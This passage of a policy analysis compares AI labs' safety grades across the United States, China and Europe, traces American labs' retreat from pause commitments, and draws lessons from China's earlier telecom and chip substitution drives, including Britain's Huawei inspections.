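| Mistral | Demand for a national supplier, no chip limits | F | 0.33 | Not graded | No |
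| Anthropic | Neither | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Neither | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Neither | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | Yes |
| Meta | Neither | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | Yes |
| xAI | Neither | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | No |

The American companies average 1.78 grade points and the Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart, about twice that gap. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average falls to 0.99, not far above the Chinese figure. The main thing to explain is why these three companies score so much higher than the other six.

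Substitution pressure could still partly explain weak safety investment at the Chinese labs, but it can't explain it at xAI, which can buy Nvidia's best chips and competes freely with other American labs. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. xAI's written framework also has no procedure linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about release.

Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, helps separate the effect of substitution pressure from that of chip limits. It benefits from European governments' wish for a domestic supplier, and the institute describes its defence work as built around European sovereignty, but unlike the Chinese labs, it can buy advanced chips. The three Chinese labs face both pressures, yet all score above Mistral, which suggests that chip limits don't do much damage to safety work.

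One company is weak evidence, and Mistral's low grade has other possible causes. The reviewers found that its leaders consistently play down frontier risks. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, because businesses that download such a model can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework. A company can write one whether or not it releases its weights, and Mistral had signed the international commitments made in Seoul in 2024, which call for one.

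### How much of the grade is disclosure?

Companies that publish more get better grades, partly because answering the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The institute also has to take companies' statements as true.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer in 2026, and they include all three companies that failed. We can roughly allow for this by comparing each company only with others that made the same choice. Among the five that answered, Z.ai came last, well behind Meta. Among the four that didn't, Alibaba came first, ahead of xAI and Mistral. So the Chinese disadvantage remains only among the companies that answered.

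The domains differ in how much their grades depend on disclosure. In risk assessment, where reviewers can grade only published tests, all three Chinese companies got an F. In current harms, which relies more on outside benchmarks and public incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, while Meta got a D− and xAI and Mistral failed. Chinese labs therefore look worst where the grade depends most on published tests, which is consistent with how very rarely they publish safety results.

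The current-harms grades are an imperfect check, though. Reviewers marked Meta down for risks to children and xAI for reports that users had made sexualised images of minors with Grok. Courts and journalists in the United States expose such harms, but similar harms in China may be less visible to a mostly Western panel.

The reviewers also attributed much of the Chinese companies' credit to regulation rather than their own initiative. They described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI. If they are right, a Chinese lab's grade reflects what Beijing requires more than how the lab responds to competition. Comparing countries can't rule out this national-regulator explanation.

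As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns, which is another reason for caution about how low all the grades are. But severe reviewers would lower every company's grade, so this matters less for comparing companies than for judging whether a C+ is good enough.

### Who rose and who fell

All three Chinese companies' scores fell between December and July, by 0.30 on average. DeepSeek's fell by 0.55, Z.ai's by 0.24 and Alibaba's by 0.11. The American companies' scores fell by only 0.08 on average. On its face, this supports the claim that substitution erodes safety investment, because the Chinese labs' scores fell while pressure on buyers to choose domestic products was growing.

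xAI fell by 0.52, almost as much as DeepSeek, without any such pressure. It had answered the survey in December and stopped in 2026. Meta did the opposite and had the only rise, of 0.22. Disclosure can't account for all of this, since Meta had also published a fuller safety framework, but it probably accounts for some.

The two editions are also not strictly comparable. The earlier one had eight companies, 35 indicators and eight reviewers. Two of those reviewers then left and one new reviewer joined. The later edition added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, both in the current-harms domain. Small changes in score can also change a letter grade. OpenAI went from C+ to C when its score fell by 0.03 points.

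The July grades are now out of date, especially for the Chinese labs. DeepSeek failed on safety frameworks because it had none when the institute gathered its evidence, but it has since published its three-tier risk policy. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 after the institute had finished gathering evidence. Both actions should help the labs' next grades, although a new policy document could raise a lab's score before it changes any of the lab's decisions.

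### The American retreat from promises to pause

Even the companies with the best grades have weakened their safety commitments. Each of the four highest-ranked American companies once promised, in some form, to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute compared successive versions of their policies.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later version |
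|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development at a "critical" threshold until safeguards are specified, with room to adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
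| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold if safeguards aren't ready | First a statement that it "may" do so, then no commitment |
| Meta | Stop development at a critical threshold | Develop with mitigations (2026) |

Anthropic's change drew the most attention because the promise to pause had been central to its reputation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. An Anthropic insider played down the break in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointing out that the company could always revise the policy and that earlier versions specifically allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. If so, the earlier promise was weaker than many people had thought, and part of the change in 2026 was that Anthropic described it more plainly.

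#### Foreign rivals or any rivals?

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic kept it in the July version.

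Neither Kaplan's remark nor the sentence about weak protections singles out foreign competitors, and OpenAI's clause applies to any other frontier developer. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic changed its policy, Chan put the leading Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones, so Anthropic's closest rivals at the time were probably American.

Foreign labs matter more in the companies' statements about a joint pause. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said that developers should be able to slow down or stop work on the most advanced models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. According to the institute, all three made their support conditional on well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time and on verifiable terms. American labs therefore cite Chinese competition as one reason for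 not stopping alone, though they also want their American rivals to stop.

This is mostly ordinary rivalry, with an international race added. Substitution policy would be the cause if American labs were cutting safety work to win buyers told to avoid foreign AI. China's purchasing rules could hardly have that effect, because the leading American labs weren't selling there. Anthropic's new condition looks more like the 2013 racing model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

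The retreat still affects the comparison between countries, because American labs are meant to be the baseline for how much a developer invests in safety without pressure to replace foreign technology. If competition lowers their investment too, the gap between them and the Chinese labs will shrink even if nothing improves in China, and any harm from substitution will be harder to detect.

A weaker promise also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller budget. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months and commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year, both of which cost money. The scores of the three leading labs hardly changed between the two editions. The labs mainly gave up a promise of time, which is one of the four parts of safety investment and perhaps the hardest to spare in a close race.

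### National model programmes

Governments outside the United States and China are also paying for domestic models, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave them a stronger reason to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and agencies in a state without a frontier developer had no contractual remedy when the models disappeared. If these organisations come to rely on frontier AI to find and repair weaknesses in power grids or hospitals, another government could remove part of their defences within days. The two researchers consider this a danger for the future more than the present, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

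They doubt that building a national frontier model is a realistic answer. The cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. At that rate, a programme that could just afford a leading model today would, on a fixed budget, have between a quarter and a twelfth of the money it needed in two years. Safety testing would have to compete for money in a budget that was already too small.

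India's AI programme has an unusually clear budget figure for safety. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion). It set aside 44% for computing power and 0.2%, about 205 million rupees, for "Safe & Trusted AI". The safety money pays for research on problems such as bias and deepfakes rather than for testing particular models, and the companies building models can spend their own money on testing. But the split shows the government's priorities when it allocated the programme's funds.

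South Korea shows how a rule about a model's origin can affect how developers build it. In 2025 the country's science ministry chose five teams to compete to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest technology companies, because part of Naver's entry used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, not because of a safety problem. Such a rule gives teams a reason to rebuild components that already exist, which takes engineering hours they can't then spend on testing.

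Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper mix of negotiated access guarantees, local control over where models run, open-weight models as a backup, and capacity shared between neighbouring countries. This would reduce a state's dependence without requiring it to match the leading labs' training budgets. It would also move some of the safety work from developers to users, because a hospital or ministry that runs a downloaded model has to supply its own filters and monitoring. The researchers argue that any organisation can learn to contain AI systems on its own infrastructure, whether or not its country has built a frontier model.

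## Did earlier drives in telecoms and semiconductors trade away security or reliability?

China's earlier drives to replace foreign technology in telecoms and semiconductors don't show a consistent sacrifice of security or reliability. In mobile networks, the government held back a domestic standard for years until it was ready. Huawei's network equipment had serious security flaws, but protection at home may not be the cause, because the company also sold the equipment in competitive markets abroad. In semiconductors, a district government put billions of yuan into a chip factory it had barely checked. Carmakers now face a target for using domestic chips that falls due three years before China expects to finish the standards for those chips.

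### A mobile standard that China waited for

In the early 2000s, Chinese mobile networks used foreign standards, and Chinese equipment makers paid royalties to the foreign companies that held the patents. TD-SCDMA, a third-generation (3G) standard that Chinese engineers developed with support from the German company Siemens, offered a way to avoid both. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved it along with two rivals, WCDMA and CDMA2000. But China Daily's *Timetable of 3G licensing* (2006) noted that TD-SCDMA was the only one of the three not yet in commercial use.

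The information industry ministry issued no 3G licences for several years instead of letting operators start with the foreign standards. The delay gave TD-SCDMA's backers time to improve the technology. At one stage the chips in the phones did badly in tests. RCR Wireless quoted Byron Wu, an analyst at the research firm iSuppli, who thought officials had to give up on the standard or delay again "until the specification is robust and ready". Officials chose to delay. They issued the licences in January 2009 and gave the one for TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator. RCR Wireless cited an estimate that China could have launched 3G on the foreign standards three years earlier.

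In this case, pressure to replace foreign standards lengthened the testing period. The invented contract described earlier helps explain why. The ministry also controlled when the foreign standards launched, so TD-SCDMA lost no customers by waiting, and a developer that loses nothing by waiting has little reason to skip tests. Officials also knew that millions of people would notice if the phones didn't work. The delay left the public with slower mobile internet for years. Duncan Clark, who chaired a telecoms consultancy in Beijing, told Knowledge at Wharton that the authorities were "now realizing the cost of that mistake".

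WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi, is a less reassuring case. In 2003 China announced that wireless equipment sold there would have to use it. The government had a real security argument, because researchers had already broken the encryption that most Wi-Fi equipment then used. But WAPI relied on a secret cipher, which foreign manufacturers could get only by working with a few approved Chinese companies. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after American protests and published the cipher in 2006. The cipher may have been sound, but until it was published, buyers would have had to take that on trust because independent cryptographers couldn't check it for weaknesses.

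### What British inspectors found in Huawei's equipment

Huawei and ZTE, two equipment makers from Shenzhen, started in the 1980s, when foreign suppliers dominated the Chinese market. Chinese policy began to favour local telephone switches in the 1990s, and state banks later lent to foreign operators that bought Chinese equipment. In 2005 Huawei's foreign orders overtook its domestic ones.

Britain was among the customers, and its government has published more than any other about the quality of Huawei's products. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the centre's staff of just under 40 needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved their work programme. A board led by the head of the NCSC reported on the centre every year, and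 the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

Huawei gave the centre its source code, the form of a program that people can read. Inspectors searched the code for flaws and reported them to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. They also tried to rebuild each program from its source code and compare the result with the software running in British networks, a check called binary equivalence. Without this check, they might have been inspecting a different program from the one in use.

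In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) concluded that the work revealed "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence". In *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019), the American law firm Skadden called the Board's report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government up to then.

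For example, Huawei's software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to track down every copy instead of updating just one. The next major version of the software had only six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

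Huawei's engineers often broke the company's own secure coding rules, which prohibited certain functions that make it easier for an attacker to corrupt a device's memory. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the unsafe functions made up between 9% and 22% of calls, depending on the type of operation. In some places, engineers had redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one, and a reviewer searching for the unsafe name could have missed it. The oversight board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice". This is a good reason not to treat an AI lab's written safety policy as evidence of what its engineers do.

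#### The $2 billion promise

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how it produced software, but such a figure proves little by itself. Britain's HCSEC Oversight Board called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". A year later, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the NCSC had still seen neither a credible plan nor a reasonable allocation of the money.

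Inspectors also found significantly more problems in 2019 than in 2018. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some badly written components, and didn't think Huawei's products were getting worse. Inspectors also found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei repaired them within the agreed time, but in the process added a command that switched off other layers of protection. The board noted that the product had already been through Huawei's improvement programme.

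In both years the NCSC blamed the defects on poor basic engineering, which left openings for many kinds of attackers. It said it did not believe that the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. The record shows that a major supplier had neglected security for years.

#### How much did inspection correct?

Inspection corrected many individual faults but had much less effect on the way Huawei worked. In 2010, the British authorities first demanded that Huawei keep proper control of its code versions and build tools. Inspectors described continuing problems in 2016, Huawei rejected their findings, and the same problems remained in 2018.

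Replacing an outdated operating system in British networks went better, though slowly. Work in the networks did not begin until 18 months after the NCSC had identified the problem. Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year and dropped out of the repair plan without being fixed. The remaining 25% still needed to be updated or replaced.

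The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* credited Huawei with "sustained progress" on known faults. The company had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, and inspectors could match the source code to the finished software for eight product builds. But the board also found "no overall improvement" that year towards the quality the NCSC expected. In Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*, the company responded by quoting the favourable passages, including one that called its progress during the pandemic "remarkable". Both accounts can be true, because a company can fix every fault an inspector finds and still produce new ones at the same rate.

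Outsiders cannot tell whether the $2 billion programme eventually worked. It was due to end in 2023, but the government has published no report since 2021, the programme's third year, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*.

### Did protection cause Huawei's defects?

The British evidence doesn't establish that a protected home market led Huawei to neglect security. No British phone company had to buy from Huawei, which competed there with Ericsson and Nokia. If competition makes suppliers careful, it should have made Huawei careful in Britain.

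Some of the defects even look like products of competition. In 2019 inspectors had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four phone companies, because Huawei had modified the same product so heavily. Huawei also tested some software in the exact configuration a customer planned to use. The board said this improved reliability in that configuration but could mask serious faults that would appear under other conditions or during an attack. Phone companies notice immediately when a network fails but are much less likely to notice 70 copies of an encryption library, so a supplier that wants their business has more reason to work on reliability than to clean up its code.

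Fast growth and low prices could also explain the defects. Protection may have contributed to both, since secure sales at home can pay for expansion abroad before a company has learned to manage its code. To test this, researchers would need to know how Huawei's rivals performed under the same inspection, but no public review of Ericsson's or Nokia's software is as deep. British officials apparently didn't assume the rivals were free of such faults, since the 2021 report describes a new telecoms security law as a way to ensure that basic flaws "are not endemic in any vendor's products".

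Huawei's replacement of American components provides evidence that substitution itself reduced security. Huawei began replacing them after the United States put it on a trade blacklist in May 2019. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which inspected Huawei's products, warned that it would need more people and skills to give the same assurance about the redesigned hardware, and that it might have to examine fewer products. The blacklist also covered HCSEC, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary, and delayed some deliveries of its testing tools. The inspectors had to move to a new company in November 2020 to escape the restrictions.

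After Washington tightened the rules again in 2020, the NCSC advised phone companies to stop buying certain Huawei products because it might no longer be able to vouch for them. The British government announced that the companies would have to remove Huawei equipment from the country's 5G networks by 2027. Huawei's forced change of suppliers fairly clearly made its equipment harder to check, whether or not the new parts were worse. The pressure came from Washington rather than Beijing, but a Chinese order to remove American parts would have created the same extra work.

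In October 2025, during a dispute with its Chinese operations, the Netherlands-based chipmaker Nexperia announced that it could no longer guarantee the quality of chips from its factory in China because it had lost oversight of production there. Nexperia had an interest in discouraging customers from buying those chips, and its statement doesn't show that they were defective. But customers can lose a quality check when a business splits along national lines, even if nobody decides to remove it.

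### The chip factory in Wuhan

In 2014 China created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy stakes in chip companies. It began with about 139 billion yuan, and later rounds in 2019 and 2024 were larger. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened inquiries into several of its executives, including its president. The inquiries suggest poor control over how the fund chose its investments, but they don't show that the companies it backed made unreliable chips. One of them, Yangtze Memory, produced advanced memory chips.

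That success encouraged another district of Wuhan to back its own project, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which was planned as an $18.5 billion venture (Caixin Global, *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ*, 2021). An investigation by the Chinese business site 36Kr, no longer online but translated by Boyd in *Billion Dollar Heist*, describes HSMC as a fraud. The founders had no experience in semiconductors. They had promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90% of the company but had paid none of it when the project began. The district government bought the other 10% for 200 million yuan. By January 2019 HSMC had received 6.5 billion yuan (almost $1 billion), all of it from the district.

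HSMC's founders promised to start with chips that only a few companies in the world could make. When an employee asked why they didn't start with something easier, one founder replied that a company making older chips would be worth 8 billion yuan, while one making advanced chips would be worth 120 billion. They hired a contractor that had never built a chip factory to put up a building from the plans of an old factory belonging to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The floor was not level, and workers had to raise the ceiling to fit the most important machine. HSMC mortgaged that machine, still unused, a month after celebrating its arrival. By July 2020 the company had collapsed.

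Some people did check HSMC. Its founder had already tried Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing without success, so other local governments evidently had doubts. But he needed only one to agree, and the South China Morning Post reported that officials in Wuhan were "quick to jump on board". ASML, the Dutch company that supplied the machine, sent inspectors, who called HSMC's engineers the best team they had seen in mainland China. They may well have been right, since HSMC had hired a former head of research at TSMC and others who followed him. But ASML was assessing whether the engineers could use the machine, so it was up to the district to check the owners' finances.

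The HSMC case shows officials rewarding an ambitious target without checking whether the company could meet it. It can't show that domestic chips are unreliable, because HSMC never sold one. In response, the national planning agency told local governments in October 2020 to assess risks better and warned that officials who backed failed projects would be held responsible.

### Domestic chips in Chinese cars

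Car chips are a closer parallel to AI safety because a faulty one can kill somebody. A conventional car contains 500 to 600 chips and an advanced electric one may contain more than 2,000, according to *National verification platform to boost auto chip quality* (Li, 2025). These chips control everything from the windows to the brakes.

In 2024 China's industry ministry asked carmakers to buy 20% to 25% of their chips from domestic suppliers by the following year. Local companies then supplied only about 10% (China Economic Review, *China urges carmakers to target 25% local chips by 2025*). Hazarika and Zhang (2025), writing for S&P Global Mobility, describe a new goal of 100% by 2027, a figure that seems to come from unnamed sources who spoke to Nikkei. Neither target is compulsory, but the government planned to give credits to carmakers that met the first. TrendForce's *Chinese Carmakers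 Reportedly Aim for 100% Domestic Chips in Vehicles by 2027* (2025) reports that suppliers heard from their customers that a rapid switch would be difficult.

Carmakers can meet a 25% target for domestic chips without taking much risk. If officials simply count chips, a car with 2,000 of them needs 500 domestic ones, and a cautious manufacturer could put all 500 where a failure would only be a nuisance. Many carmakers seem to have started this way. *Research on Test and Evaluation System of Automotive Application for Domestic Chip*, a Chinese engineering paper, found domestic chips mainly in fairly simple systems such as windows, lights and cooling. Huang and Li, in *China's auto-chip push hits reliability roadblock*, also describe carmakers as wary of putting untested domestic chips in safety-critical systems. A 100% target removes the option of keeping domestic chips out of those systems,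 which include the brakes.

#### Are the tests ready?

The usual process for approving a car chip includes tests in extreme heat and cold and can stretch development to five years. In 2024, researchers from a certification institute under China's market regulator found that no single body in the country could carry out all the necessary tests (Liu, Wu and colleagues, *Analysis of the Current Situation of Automotive Chip Certification and Testing Resources*). Chip manufacturers ran the main reliability test themselves and used different criteria to judge it, so carmakers had difficulty trusting the results. Of 46 certification items, 20 had no nationally accredited laboratory.

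The gap is real, but the count slightly overstates it because one of the 20 items is the part of an international standard that defines its vocabulary, which no laboratory needs to test. The researchers also found that large foreign chipmakers certify their own products and that no authoritative independent tester exists anywhere. Self-testing is therefore normal in this industry, but the new Chinese suppliers lack the long records that help customers decide whether to believe the foreign companies.

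China has been building the missing checks, but more slowly than it has raised the targets.

| Year | Target for domestic chips | Standards and testing |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None reported | Ministry plans a national set of car-chip standards |
| 2025 | 25% | More than 30 standards due, and the first national testing platform opens late in the year |
| 2026 | None reported | Five certification standards take effect on 1 October |
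| 2027 | 100% | New rules require reliability tests for whole cars |
| 2030 | None reported | More than 70 standards due, enough to cover typical uses |

The Shenzhen testing platform has 13 laboratories and belongs to two state-owned companies. TrendForce's *China Launches First State-Level Auto Chip Testing Platform* (2025) reports that it is expected to both improve quality and speed up the switch to domestic chips. These aims can be compatible, because carmakers used to send different kinds of chip to different institutions, and testing them all in one place saves time without dropping a test. The five standards of 2026 also serve both aims, since AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China introduces 5 automotive chip certification standards for 2026* describes them as a way to help local chips qualify for production cars.

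There is no good evidence so far that domestic chips have made Chinese cars less safe. Failure rates for domestic and foreign chips in the same car models would help settle this, but carmakers rarely publish them.

Ordinary competition is also a serious alternative explanation for any decline in testing. Caixin Global's *China sets stricter entry rules to rein in rushed car launches* (2026) reports that the rules for whole cars respond to manufacturers rushing new models to market amid fierce competition. Zhang (2026), in *以长期能力匹配中国车企"快"需求*, reports that Chinese carmakers' speed pressures both domestic and foreign chip companies to complete their checks faster. Foreign suppliers gain nothing from a local-content target, so the target can't be the reason they have to hurry.

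### How these cases compare with AI

The cases differ in ways that affect how much they can tell us about AI models.

| Case | Who tests the product | Who bears the cost of failure | Can buyers see the faults? | Do export customers impose standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-SCDMA | Industry and government, before licensing | China Mobile and its subscribers | Yes, for poor service | Barely, as few foreign operators used it |
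| Huawei in Britain | Huawei, then HCSEC | Phone companies and their users | Poor service yes, security flaws rarely | Yes, through HCSEC |
| HSMC | ASML checked the engineers, but nobody effectively checked the owners | The district, contractors and unpaid workers | Engineers could once they saw the factory | No, as it had no products |
| Car chips | Chipmakers and carmakers, with a state platform since 2025 | Drivers, and carmakers through recalls | Sometimes only after years of use | Yes, for cars and chips sold abroad |
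| Chinese AI models | Labs, CAICT if they volunteer, and outside testers, often after release | Customers if an agent is hijacked, strangers if someone misuses the model | Poor answers yes, weak safeguards rarely | Little so far |

The most important difference is probably who is harmed by a failure. A carmaker that installs a bad brake chip may have to recall thousands of cars, which gives it a reason to resist a government target. With AI, as noted earlier, hijacking harms the customer, but misuse mostly harms strangers. AI customers are therefore likely to show similar caution about hijacking and reliability, but not about misuse.

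Buyers notice unreliable equipment more easily than insecure equipment. Chinese officials waited for TD-SCDMA because everyone would have noticed a bad phone network, while British phone companies got reliable service from equipment with hundreds of security problems. Weak safeguards in an AI model are also hard for buyers to notice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Research on Safety and Reliability Certification Scheme for Automotive-Grade Chip Products* that most carmakers didn't understand the technical requirements for chips well and relied too heavily on foreign test results. A provincial government choosing a language model is unlikely to judge its safeguards any better without help.

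Britain could impose an inspection centre on Huawei because British phone companies were paying customers. Foreign users of Chinese AI have less leverage when they download a model for free, since they have no contract to cancel. Labs that sell services abroad, such as MiniMax, are more exposed to this pressure. A large foreign customer could ask to see their internal safety tests before signing, as Britain asked to see Huawei's code.

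HCSEC's inspectors in Banbury spent years trying to prove that the Huawei software they examined was the software in use. Outside testers who download an open-weight AI model don't have this problem, but they can learn much less about how a developer works from weights than from source code. If they show that a jailbreak succeeds, the lab can block it without anyone learning whether the lab has become more careful. Huawei's record suggests that this kind of testing will get many flaws fixed but do little to improve a lab's practices unless testers can also examine how the lab trains and checks its models.

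The lesson about targets also applies to AI. A state firm told to replace a quarter of its foreign software could leave the riskiest systems until last, just as carmakers started with the chips for windows and lights. Document 79 reportedly gives firms less room to do this, because it calls for all their foreign software to be replaced by 2027. Beijing's warning after HSMC's failure suggests that one remedy is to hold managers accountable for failures of the domestic models they choose, as well as for the pace of replacement.

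AI compares worst with the earlier cases on repairs. Britain knew where its Huawei equipment was, and the maker cooperated, yet after two years of work only about half of the affected circuit boards had been updated or replaced. Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Testing after release, which was much of what helped in Britain, is therefore less useful for these models, and more depends on what the developer checks before publishing the weights.
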